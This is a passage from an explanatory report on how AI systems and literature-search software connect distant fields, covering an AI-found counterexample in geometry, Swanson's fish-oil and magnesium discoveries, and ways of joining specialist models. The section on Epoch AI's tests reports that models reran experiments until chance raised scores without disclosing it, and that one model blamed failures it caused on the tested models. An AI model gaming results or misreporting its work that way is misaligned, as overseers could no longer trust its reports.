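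The fields were also less separate than they look. Erdős's own grid used number theory. Alon and colleagues point out that mathematicians had already used infinite class field towers to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres, and that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes of ideals for another purpose. As with Turing's paper, the distance depends on the choice of components. Erdős's grid is close to other number fields, even though discrete geometry seems far from class field theory.

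### How original mathematicians think it is

Gowers suggests judging a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints can be written as k yes-or-no answers, and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly:

2^k + t

The first term is there because an expert with no hints could try all 2^k possible sequences. Surprising hints should count for more. For the unit distance problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related Erdős problem, which brought several surprising ideas into geometry.

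Gowers would still have recommended the paper for publication in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. He thinks current models have an advantage on problems where encyclopaedic knowledge and patience can uncover a surprising connection, provided the proof is not too complex. He also expects AI to soon solve many problems that will be harder to explain away as the result of knowledge and patience.

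Shankar was more impressed, and wrote that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Bloom's view is in between. The result surprised him, but less so once he learned that it was a counterexample built by extending Erdős's method. He thinks it shows that number theory is much more relevant to such problems than people suspected, but it offers no powerful new geometric tools.

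Mathematicians have already reused the method. Besides improving δ, Sawin examined whether it could help with two related problems, about the number of *different* distances between points and about unit distances in three dimensions. He found serious obstacles to both. The connection may help with other problems in geometry, but it doesn't transfer automatically, even to closely related ones.

### Whether the model had to be general

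OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search for proofs. This makes it a fairly clear example of one broad system connecting two fields without human help. It also weakens Branwen's two explanations, since the model apparently needed neither idle time nor the ability to update its parameters.

But the proof uses only mathematics. A specialist model trained on all of mathematics would have had both Erdős's grid and class field towers in its training data, and might have done just as well. The case is evidence against relying on a separate system for each branch of mathematics, but it isn't evidence on whether a system that proves theorems also needs training in chemistry. Training on other subjects may have improved the model's general reasoning, but nobody has published a comparison with an equally capable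 model trained only on mathematics.

Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they did studying the model's proof. But she adds that nobody had a reason to assemble that group or have it work on this problem. That fits the economic model in which the main difficulty with a team is forming it, and it is probably the best argument for a broad system here. However, Wood had already seen the answer when she made this judgment, and Tsimerman warns that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was.

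The problem was also unusually suitable for this kind of search. OpenAI took it from a collection of Erdős's problems, so one side of the connection was already fixed. Among a million concepts, that leaves a million possible partners to try instead of 500 billion pairs. Mathematicians could then check the answer conclusively and fairly quickly because a complete argument fits into a few pages, whereas a proposed link between a drug and a disease might take years to check. Wood also points out that one success doesn't show how often models have claimed proofs that turned out to be wrong.

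### Other discoveries by general models

The unit distance result is unusual because there is a detailed account of which ideas it joined. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is a more important problem, and people proved it with AI in November 2026. But there is no readable account of that proof yet, so it is too early to say whether the proof joins distant fields or goes deeper into one.

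Outside mathematics, the clearest examples join fields that are close together. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a set of software agents built on general-purpose language models. The agents read the literature on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed treating it by helping certain eye cells clear away debris. After people tested a first set of drugs, Robin analysed the results and suggested ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma. Ripasudil worked well in laboratory cells, but this does not show that it helps patients.

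Like the halicin discovery, Robin's suggestion was a new use for an existing drug. But both diseases affect the eye, and researchers had already linked the same class of drugs to macular degeneration. Robin also relied on people to run the experiments. Its work shows that general models can do useful work on both ideas and data, though a careful ophthalmologist could have made the same connection.

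### Failures to find a new method

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent something when there was no proof to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of processor time and asked them for a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. The goal was to match a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen that invention or had access to the internet.

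GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35 per cent of the human method's improvement. This fell to 15 per cent after Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training and excluded gains from repeating runs. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up.

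Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better, but still fell short of it, so the difficulty wasn't only a lack of ideas. The test involved a single invention within machine learning, so it doesn't show how well models would connect distant subjects. It does show that when results are noisy, a useless training method can look good by luck, unlike a flawed proof, which fails when someone checks it.

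Epoch AI found a similar gap between ideas and execution in its own office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as planning research projects, using the standards they apply to employees. The best models met 65 per cent of the requirements. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

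In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the standard for employees. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, whereas the model working on the unit distance problem tried many approaches. Perhaps this is because an open-ended project, unlike a mathematical problem, gives no signal when an approach has failed.

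An earlier experiment suggests that people may also overrate the ideas models produce. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had 49 language-processing researchers write proposals, then had 79 reviewers score these and an AI system's proposals without knowing which were which. Reviewers rated the AI proposals more novel, at 5.64 out of 10, compared with 4.84 for the human ones. In a follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned proposal. Once reviewers saw the finished projects, scores for the AI ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas, and the AI's advantage disappeared.

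The AI system also repeated itself. Only around 200 of the roughly 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic were distinct. Running many copies of one broad model may therefore be like Hong and Page's team of top performers, whose members all get stuck in the same places. The models in this experiment are now old, but the problem could persist wherever thousands of scientists consult the same few systems.

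### AI use across millions of papers

Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans published the largest study of this question in *Nature* in 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But their papers as a group covered a range of topics about 4.6 per cent narrower. Papers that built on the same AI-assisted work also engaged with one another 22 per cent less.

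Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards subjects that already have plenty of data. This is plausible, since AlphaFold needed a large archive of protein structures, but their study is observational, and scientists who adopt AI may already have been more productive or worked in data-rich areas. The study also covers several decades, and for most of that time "AI" in science meant specialist tools such as image classifiers, so its results may apply more to narrow systems than to general ones. A field can also become narrower overall even if individual papers connect more distant subjects, for instance if everyone makes the same unusual connection.

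Research on language models alone is more encouraging about what scientists read. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues analysed about two million preprints, which are papers posted online before journal publication. They estimated which scientists had begun writing with language models from changes in the wording of their abstracts. These scientists then posted at least a third more papers, and cited more books and newer, less famous work. Citing a wider range of sources could help scientists combine more distant knowledge, but chatbots may simply have suggested the extra references.

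References may become a worse guide to recombination as AI writes more of the literature. Wood notes that OpenAI's original paper left out closely related earlier work, although the model was in some sense familiar with it. Owen and Bye's models copied methods and barely acknowledged them.

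## Finding links between separate literatures with specialised software

People searched published research for missed connections long before language models could help. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson read about Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. Patients tended to have unusually viscous blood and platelets (the cells that start clots) that clumped easily. Separate research had found that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help patients, an idea nobody had published before.

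The argument drew on 25 articles about fish oil and 34 about the blood changes in Raynaud's. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call such literatures complementary because together they contain useful information that neither contains alone. They were especially interested in pairs that do not cite each other and that no third article cites together, since a reader following references would never get from one to the other.

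Researchers at Albany Medical College then gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a benefit only for primary Raynaud's, the kind that no other illness causes. Cold no longer brought on an attack in 5 of the 11 primary patients who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. If fish oil did nothing, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of a gap at least this large in its favour. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson took the trial as support for the method. The trial's abstract gives a medical reason for trying fish oil and doesn't mention Swanson, so the doctors may have had the idea independently. EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* still describes the evidence for such supplements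 as preliminary.

### The A-B-C procedure

Swanson's reasoning became a standard procedure, which researchers call literature-based discovery. In a typical version, C is a disease, A is a substance that might treat it, and B is whatever links them:

1. Choose C and collect the articles about it.
2. List the terms in those articles that might serve as B, such as "blood viscosity".
3. Search the rest of the literature for each B, and list the substances that appear with it.
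4. Remove any substance that already appears in an article about C.
5. Rank the remaining substances, for instance by how many B terms link them to C, and read the articles behind the most promising.

Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025), in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery*, call this open discovery. In closed discovery, the researcher already suspects a link between a particular A and C, and looks for the B terms they share. Swanson found the fish oil link by going through titles by hand, and later developed the Arrowsmith software with Neil Smalheiser.

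The software only matches terms, which requires no knowledge of what a platelet is but also produces absurd links. Preiss and Stevenson (2017), in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, give the example of "cold", which can mean a viral infection or, as an abbreviation, chronic obstructive lung disease. Ventilators treat the lung disease and rhinoviruses cause the infection, so a program that doesn't distinguish the two meanings will link ventilators with rhinoviruses. When they tried to reproduce the fish oil discovery, one version of their system connected fish oil to Raynaud's through "operating theatre" and "set of teeth".

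### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988 Swanson published eleven indirect links between migraine and a lack of magnesium. For example, drugs that block calcium channels can prevent migraines, and magnesium also blocks these channels. Magnesium inhibits spreading depression, a wave of altered activity in the brain that seems to play a part in migraine. People with migraine also have platelets that clump easily, and magnesium, like fish oil, makes platelets less likely to clump.

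The direct connection wasn't entirely new. *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011) describes a 1973 German article by a doctor, Vosgerau, who had stopped migraine attacks in ten patients with magnesium injections. Other researchers cited the article only twice in the next 15 years. An earlier report took up six sentences in a book on magnesium.

In the ten years after Swanson's paper, Vosgerau's article and two other early reports received about 57 citations, and all but two of the citing articles also cited Swanson. Swanson suspected that doctors had ignored Vosgerau because nobody knew how magnesium could affect migraine, and that eleven possible mechanisms made the treatment worth investigating. So the search may have been most useful for explaining a result that somebody had already found.

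Later trials were mostly encouraging. *Magnesium and Migraine*, a 2025 review, describes a 2015 assessment of four placebo-controlled trials. Three found some benefit, but the assessors considered the evidence limited. A larger analysis in 2016 found that oral magnesium made attacks less frequent and less intense, although some of its trials combined magnesium with other substances. *Dietary Modulation of Migraine*, a 2026 review, finds that most trials support magnesium, but mentions two in which it did not reduce the number of attacks.

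### How researchers test these systems

Many developers test a new system on Swanson's discoveries. They give it only the articles published before the discovery and check how highly it ranks fish oil or magnesium. The rankings vary widely. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a simple count of shared relationships put fish oil 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium 166th for migraine. A later system, in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, ranked magnesium first.

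Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, objects that the field has relied on the same few examples to test its systems for three decades. Developers know the answers and may adjust a system until it finds them. The original examples also weren't a neutral sample, because Swanson had both conditions. Moreau describes the field as "built on sand" and thinks poor testing may be one reason few biomedical researchers use its tools.

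A test called time-slicing uses many more cases. Developers give the system everything published up to a certain date and count how many of its proposed links appear in later articles. Preiss and Stevenson did this with medical articles up to the end of 2005 and checked the proposals against almost 1.2 million new pairs of concepts from 2006 to 2015. With little filtering, their system proposed 1.05 billion pairs, of which 0.05 per cent later appeared. When they discarded links through terms that connect to almost everything, such as "patient", it proposed 131 million, of which 0.16 per cent appeared. But the stricter version missed about 60 per cent of the correct pairs the looser one had found.

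Both figures are poor measures of how many discoveries the system made. Two terms can appear together without anyone having discovered anything, as when an article mentions both Alzheimer's disease and the elderly. Moreau thinks most of the pairs in such tests are of this kind. A true link that nobody has investigated also counts as an error.

The test therefore favours links that people were about to find anyway. Suppose two systems each propose 100 links, and 40 of each system's links are true. If the first system's links are all in busy areas of research, scientists might publish 35 of the true ones within ten years. If the second system's links are between fields whose members never meet, scientists might publish only two. The first system would score 35 per cent and the second 2 per cent, although the second system's true links would include far more that scientists didn't already suspect.

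### Avoiding the crowd

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, made use of this weakness. They first showed that knowing which topics scientists work on makes it easier to predict what they will find. They built a network of papers, authors, materials and properties, and had a program take random walks through it. A walk might start at a property such as ferroelectricity, move to a random paper that mentions it, then to one of that paper's authors, and then to a material mentioned in another paper by that author. If two literatures have no authors in common, walks rarely cross from one to the other.

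The model then proposed the 50 materials closest to each property. For three energy-related properties, using papers from before 2001, its predictions were right about twice as often as those of an earlier model that used only the text of the papers. For drugs that might treat 100 diseases, they were right 43 per cent more often. Two versions of the model proposed treatments and vaccines for COVID-19, and 36 and 38 per cent of these entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10 per cent for the text model. Sourati and Evans describe the improvement as 350 to 400 per cent, but these figures put it at 280 per cent at most. Entering a trial means only that experts thought a treatment or vaccine was worth testing.

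A version without authors, which walked only between materials and properties, also did much better than the text model, so some of the improvement didn't depend on information about people. Including authors helped most when there was little research on a subject. The model could also predict who would make a discovery. Of the 50 scientists it ranked as most likely to find a new thermoelectric or ferroelectric material, 40 per cent did so within a year. Discoveries of this kind seem to come mainly from people who already have a connection to both the material and the property.

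Sourati and Evans then reversed the method to look for what they call "alien" hypotheses, which are plausible but unlikely to occur to scientists. They scored each material on its plausibility, judged from the text of earlier papers, and on its distance from the property in the network of authors. A setting called β controls how much each score counts. At 0 only plausibility counts, and at 1 only distance does. Negative values favour materials that scientists are likely to think of.

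As β rose, scientists published fewer of the proposed links and usually took longer to reach those they did publish. By the end of the study, they had published none of the COVID-19 proposals made with β above 0.4. To judge ideas that nobody had tested, Sourati and Evans used theoretical scores, such as the calculated electrical performance of a material or how close a drug's targets are to the proteins involved in a disease. These scores stayed high until β reached about 0.4, and at some values of β they exceeded the average for published discoveries. The best range was usually 0.2 to 0.3, which puts most of the weight on plausibility and only some on avoiding ideas that scientists were likely to reach themselves.

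This is the most direct attempt to find out whether scientists neglect good distant combinations, but it included no laboratory tests. Scores were available for only about 45 per cent of the properties and diseases. Scientists may also avoid a material for reasons the scores leave out, such as cost or toxicity. A drug that acts near the right proteins can still harm patients or fail to help them.

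### Research ideas rated by group leaders

Gu and Krenn (2026), in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, asked scientists what they thought of research ideas generated by a system called SciMuse. It contains a network of 123,128 scientific concepts, linking any two that appear together in the title or abstract of any of 58 million papers. To suggest a collaboration between two researchers, SciMuse takes concepts from their recent papers, and GPT-4, a general-purpose model, proposes a project that combines them.

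They sent personalised proposals to leaders of research groups at the Max Planck Society in Germany. Of the 267 they invited, 110 took part, and gave 4,451 ratings from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). Each proposal paired the person rating it with an unnamed colleague, who might be from the same institute or from a distant field. GPT-4 always saw the titles of both researchers' papers, but only some proposals started from a pair of concepts from the network:

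| Concepts given to GPT-4 | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A pair predicted to attract many citations | 2.35 | 23% |
| A random pair | 2.45 | 25% |
| None | 2.41 | 26% |

The specialised part of SciMuse therefore did not make the ideas more interesting, but it was more useful for choosing among them. A small neural network was trained on the ratings, using only data from the concept network and not the proposals themselves. About 49 per cent of its top five proposals received a 4 or 5, roughly twice the overall rate. GPT-4o, which was given no ratings, reached 46 per cent.

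Group leaders found proposals less interesting when the two researchers' fields were further apart. The correlation was clear but weak (−0.22). Gu and Krenn warn against concluding that distant combinations are less interesting in themselves. The person rating each proposal was always one of the two researchers, so a more distant partner also made the project further from the rater's own work. Separating the two explanations would require ratings from people outside the proposed collaboration. Familiarity does not always raise ratings, since evaluators in the medical grant competition were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise.

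Interest in a project also does not show that it will succeed. The group leaders did not have to carry out any of the projects, and in the experiment by Si and colleagues, AI-generated ideas lost their advantage once researchers tried them.

### Searching for analogies

The A-B-C procedure works only if both literatures use the same terms, or terms that a dictionary can match. Papers on fish oil and papers on Raynaud's disease both mentioned blood viscosity. A similar search would probably have missed the link between relay circuits and Boolean logic, because engineers wrote about contacts and logicians about propositions. Finding that link requires comparing structures, as in a far analogy.

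Tom Hope and colleagues built an analogy search engine in 2017. They had online workers mark the text about purpose and the text about mechanism in product descriptions, then trained a neural network to represent the two separately. A designer could then search for products with a similar purpose but a different mechanism. In an experiment, people who saw these results were more likely to produce creative ideas than those who saw results from ordinary text search.

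Hyeonsu Kang and colleagues extended the approach to scientific papers in 2022 and tried it on problems that scientists were working on. The scientists had the most success with papers that matched their problem partly rather than closely. Fu and colleagues similarly suggested that a middle distance might be best for designers. These engines retrieve possible sources without general competence, but a scientist still has to adapt the mechanism and decide whether it could work.

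Recent successors often rely on language models. Gu and Krenn mention IdeaSynth, a 2025 system that develops ideas using feedback from the literature, and Scideator, which recombines elements of research papers with a person's help. *HypER* (2025) trains a fairly small language model, with 3.8 billion parameters, to check the reasoning that connects one paper to the next. Small models are not necessarily narrow, though, because most language models learn from text on many subjects.

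Language models can also have a limited role, helping to clean the data but not proposing connections. Kastrin and colleagues describe a search for COVID-19 drugs in which they used BERT, an early language model, only to select accurate statements from papers. Other algorithms then predicted the missing links.

### What people still have to do

The older programs are good evidence that a system can point to a distant connection without being competent in either field. Arrowsmith could list the terms that two literatures shared, and Sourati and Evans's random walks used no general-purpose model. SciMuse is much weaker evidence, because GPT-4 wrote all its proposals and did just as well without the concept network.

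The narrow programs leave people with an enormous number of false links. Someone who spent ten minutes on each of Preiss and Stevenson's filtered candidates would need about 100 hours to find one that later appeared in print, and even that one might be trivial. A general-purpose model could do much of this reading, which is probably the strongest reason to include one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that these systems should work with claims and evidence instead of noting which words appear together. The systems would then have to recognise when articles disagree, for example about whether a substance raises or lowers blood viscosity.

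Someone also has to work out a mechanism. Swanson thought that deciding which shared terms could form part of a biological pathway generally required human expertise. That expertise need not include formal training in both fields, since Swanson was not a physician. But both famous examples were within medicine, where the articles share much of their vocabulary and an outsider can look up the rest. Judging a proposed link between number theory and immunology, for example, might require much more knowledge of both.

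Even a treatment with a good mechanism needs a clinical trial, which can take far longer than the literature search. Swanson published the eleven links between magnesium and migraine in 1988, and 27 years later reviewers still considered the evidence for treating migraine with magnesium limited.

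## Joining specialist AI models: shared representations or interfaces

Literature searches join fields by matching words in published articles. AI models can exchange much more than words, including the numbers they calculate while working out an answer. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend combining specialist models, which might give scientists the benefits of broad knowledge without a single broad model if the specialists can share enough information.

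A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called vectors, and transforms them layer by layer into an answer. Two models can communicate through an interface, an agreed format for passing on results, such as text, a data file or a function call. Or they can use a shared representation, in which vectors from both domains interact before there is an answer.

### Ways to join two models

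The table runs from the loosest connection to the tightest.

| Method | What passes across | What gets lost, or what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A person carries results | Whatever the person thinks is relevant | Anything the person overlooks |
| Text or function calls | Answers in an agreed form | Alternatives the model considered, and anything the form has no place for |
| An adapter | One model's vectors, translated for the other | Features with no counterpart in the receiving model |
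| Cross-attention | Vectors from many layers, throughout the calculation | Needs access to both models and examples of the joint task |
| Merging weights | The parameters themselves | Skills that depend on conflicting parameters |
| Training one model on everything | Training data from every field | Possibly some specialist accuracy |

A function call can give an agent several kinds of information from a specialist model. In *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on drug discovery, agents call Boltz-2, a model that predicts how a protein and a small molecule fit together and runs as a separate service. An agent sends it a molecule and gets back the predicted structure, two confidence scores, an estimate of how strongly the molecule binds, and the probability that it binds at all. The agent can use Boltz-2 without knowing how it works, as researchers did with the Kinect.

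An adapter is a small network that translates vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes one called vec2vec, which translates between models that encode text. To convert a vector v from model 1 into one that suits model 2, it calculates:

B₂(T(A₁(v)))

A₁ converts the vector into a common form, T is a network that both models share, and B₂ converts the result into model 2's form. The developers trained the adapter so that a vector translated into the other model's form and back would end up where it started, and so that vectors from the two models would look alike in the common form. This training did not require both models' vectors for the same text.

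The simplest way to merge weights is to average them. If a parameter is 0.8 in one network and 0.2 in the other, it becomes 0.5. This can work when both networks started as copies of the same model, because a given parameter probably does a similar job in each. In unrelated networks it may do different jobs, and the average may do neither. A protein model and a language model usually don't even have the same number of parameters.

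### What a protein's shape leaves out

Suppose a chemist wants to know which molecules will bind to a protein. A structure model such as AlphaFold could predict the protein's shape and pass only that shape, as a list of coordinates, to a docking program. The docking program would then try each molecule in many positions and score the fit.

An interface is sometimes enough to join specialist models. *AlphaFold accelerated discovery of psychotropic agonists targeting the trace amine–associated receptor 1* describes a search for drugs that act on TAAR1, a receptor in the brain. Researchers picked molecules by docking them against AlphaFold's predicted shape of the receptor. When they tested these molecules, 60 per cent were active, more than twice the rate they got with an older way of predicting the shape. *Structure based discovery of antipsychotic-like TAAR1 agonists* reports that another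 team had less success using almost the same docking program with an experimentally measured structure. But the AlphaFold team had used knowledge of chemistry to choose among many predicted shapes, keeping those that best separated known active molecules from decoys.

In other cases the protein's shape helped little. *Benchmarking AlphaFold‐enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery* tested whether docking could predict which antibacterial compounds act on which proteins. With AlphaFold's structures, the average score was 0.48, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Measured structures did no better, at 0.46, so errors in AlphaFold's structures can't have been the main problem.

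Small errors do matter for docking, which predicts exactly how a molecule sits in a protein. *How accurately can one predict drug binding modes using AlphaFold models?* reports that AlphaFold's binding pockets differ from measured ones by about as much as two measured pockets of the same protein differ when each holds a different molecule. Yet docking was much less accurate with AlphaFold's structures than with measured ones.

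A structure model contains more information than the shape it produces. Many such models first estimate how far apart each pair of atoms might be. If a protein moves, a model might give a 50 per cent chance that two atoms are 4 ångströms apart and a 50 per cent chance that they are 10 apart. A single set of coordinates can show only one of these distances, or a compromise of 7, which has a low predicted probability. A chemistry model with access to the probabilities could allow for both distances.

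*TerraBind* (Rossi, Pederson and colleagues, 2026), from the drug company Terray Therapeutics, describes a system that works this way. The system joins two existing specialist models without changing either. One was trained on about 65 million protein sequences, and the other on more than a billion small molecules. A new network combines their vectors and predicts the probability that the distance between each pair of particles falls in each of 64 ranges. Another network predicts binding strength from the vectors and these probabilities, without receiving any coordinates.

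For a binding site with 160 protein units and a molecule of 40 atoms, the coordinates are 600 numbers. The system uses a vector of 128 numbers for each pair of units or atoms, which makes about 1.8 million numbers even without the pairs within the protein. Many of these must be redundant, but some of the extra information is useful. For example, the more certain the network was about the distances between a molecule and a protein, the more strongly the two tended to bind. A file containing only the most likely shape would omit that certainty, although its designers could add a confidence score once they knew it was relevant.

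Across 18 of the company's own drug targets, the system's predictions correlated about 20 per cent more strongly with measured binding than Boltz-2's. Coordinates may therefore be unnecessary, but the comparison doesn't directly test a shape against internal features, because Boltz-2 uses both to predict binding. The systems also had different training data, and the company was testing its own product.

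Microsoft's discovery tool BioEmu uses AlphaFold 2's internal vectors to generate many shapes that a protein might adopt, according to *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics*. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* explains that some of these shapes contain "cryptic" pockets. These pockets are open only some of the time, so a chemist who had only the most likely shape might never think of designing a drug to fit one.

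A model's internal features don't always transfer to a new task. King, Cornwall and colleagues (2025) adapted Boltz-2 to predict how strongly two proteins bind (*On fine-tuning Boltz-2 for protein-protein affinity prediction*). The adapted model did worse than models that use only the proteins' sequences, though combining vectors from both kinds of model improved the predictions.

A predicted shape is therefore enough for someone who needs to know roughly what a protein looks like, such as a bee researcher using AlphaFold's database. A model's internal features are more useful when the answer depends on movement, uncertainty or several alternatives. But people knew about the link between the fields before they built these systems, as they did with AlphaFold.

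### A task that neither model could do alone

Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmented LLMs*, joined language models using cross-attention, a mechanism that lets one network pick out relevant information from another's vectors. They call the method CALM. At selected layers, the main model's vectors, H_B, become:

H_B + cross-attention(H_B, translated H_A)

H_A stands for the specialist model's vectors, which a small adapter first converts to the right size. Training changes only the connections between the two models.

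To test whether the combined models could do something neither could do alone, the researchers trained a small model to memorise 25,000 codes, each standing for a number. The larger model could do arithmetic but had never seen the codes. The table shows the percentage of problems each solved.

| Task | Code model | Arithmetic model | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace codes with numbers | 98.1 | 0.0 | 92.9 |
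| Do arithmetic with numbers | 4.2 | 73.7 | 72.0 |
| Do arithmetic with codes | 0.7 | 0.0 | 84.3 |

The joined system could do arithmetic with codes, which neither model could do alone. The connections were trained on examples covering only a fifth of the codes, so the system had learned a general way for one model to use the other's knowledge.

A text interface would also have worked here. The code model could have written out each problem in numbers and passed it to the arithmetic model. If their errors were independent, they would have solved 98.1 per cent of 73.7 per cent, or about 72 per cent of the problems. The joined system did better, though training the connections may also have given it practice with this type of problem.

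Bansal and colleagues then joined a general model to one trained on less common languages. This improved translation into English for 175 of 192 languages. When they replaced the specialist with an untrained network, only 43 improved, so most of the benefit came from the specialist's training.

They also compared CALM with training the general model further on the specialist's data. The retrained model was slightly better at translation and much better at writing short programs, solving 43 per cent of one set of problems, compared with 32 per cent for CALM. But it lost some of its other skills. It scored 27 per cent on school mathematics in widely spoken languages, compared with 33 per cent for CALM, and became worse at explaining code. These models are now old, and today's developers may be better at preventing such losses, but the trade-off is a reason to keep specialist models separate.

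CALM is less suited to finding unsuspected connections, because someone has to choose the two models and supply examples of the combined skill. No one can supply examples of a connection that hasn't been thought of. CALM might still generalise to new cases of a known kind of connection, as it did with the codes.

Language models can also pass each other their caches, the vectors they store for text they have already processed. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) reports that this was more efficient than exchanging text and gave better results. Text evidently leaves out something useful, at least when language models communicate with each other.

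### Whether separate models develop similar representations

Translating between models would be easier if they represented the world in much the same way. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their representations converge on a common model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

In one test, researchers give two models matching items, such as photographs and their captions, and find the ten items that each model places closest to a given one. If the models share four of the ten, that item scores 0.4. With 1,000 items, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Other tests, called global, compare the whole arrangement of items.

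*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that the global tests make large models look more alike than they are. Longer vectors produce more similarity by chance. Studies also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 scores, and the highest can be large even if the models have nothing in common.

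Their solution is a null model, similar to the shuffled references in citation studies. They randomly reassign captions to photographs, recalculate the score many times, and count only similarity beyond what the random pairings produce. After this correction, most of the global convergence disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

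Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction for picking the best layers can itself remove a global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but accepts that nobody agrees on what the models are converging towards. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 on a global measure of similarity, and trained ones 0.612. Some of the similarity therefore seems to come from the networks' design rather than from anything they learned about the world.

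Scientific models' representations also show some convergence. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Models that receive a molecule as text had representations partly similar to those of models that receive its atoms' 3D positions. Materials models with better predictions also had representations more similar to those of the best model.

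But when Edamadaka and colleagues tested structures very different from the training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. The representations were similar mainly because they had all lost the details that distinguish one structure from another. This is a serious problem for discovery, which often involves unfamiliar structures, and translating the representations from one model to another would not restore those details.

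All these tests also need items that both models can process. A photograph and its caption describe the same thing, as do a protein's sequence and its structure. There is no obvious equivalent for a model of proteins and a model of number theory. Convergence should therefore help most when the fields study the same objects, and least when they are furthest apart.

### Two facts in one model

Training one model on everything avoids the need for translation, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will combine what it knows. Researchers test this with "two-hop" questions, which require linking two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked them where Russ's spouse was born.

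The models had learned both facts and usually answered correctly when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance unless the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt.

Models could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. They recalled the invented facts more than 99 per cent of the time and the real ones about 65 per cent. They answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with the roughly 64 per cent they would have answered correctly if they had always combined the facts they knew.

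Balesni and colleagues suspected that a model learns "Hay" as an answer to give, in a form it can't use to look up the next fact. Zhiyun Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found good evidence for this. After further training taught a model that someone had changed nationality, it gave the new country when asked. But its internal vectors for "the country she is a citizen of" still mostly resembled those for the old country, so it often got questions about that country's leader wrong. Shi added a training step that made these vectors match the model's normal representation of the new country. On one model, accuracy rose from 30 to 71 per cent, above its 54 per cent on facts from its original training.

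Newer models are better at this without special treatment. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of two-hop and 34 per cent of three-hop questions right. Gemini's scores are less certain because users can't fully turn off its reasoning. Its two-hop score was also only 46 per cent without filler text, a count from 1 to 300 added after the question.

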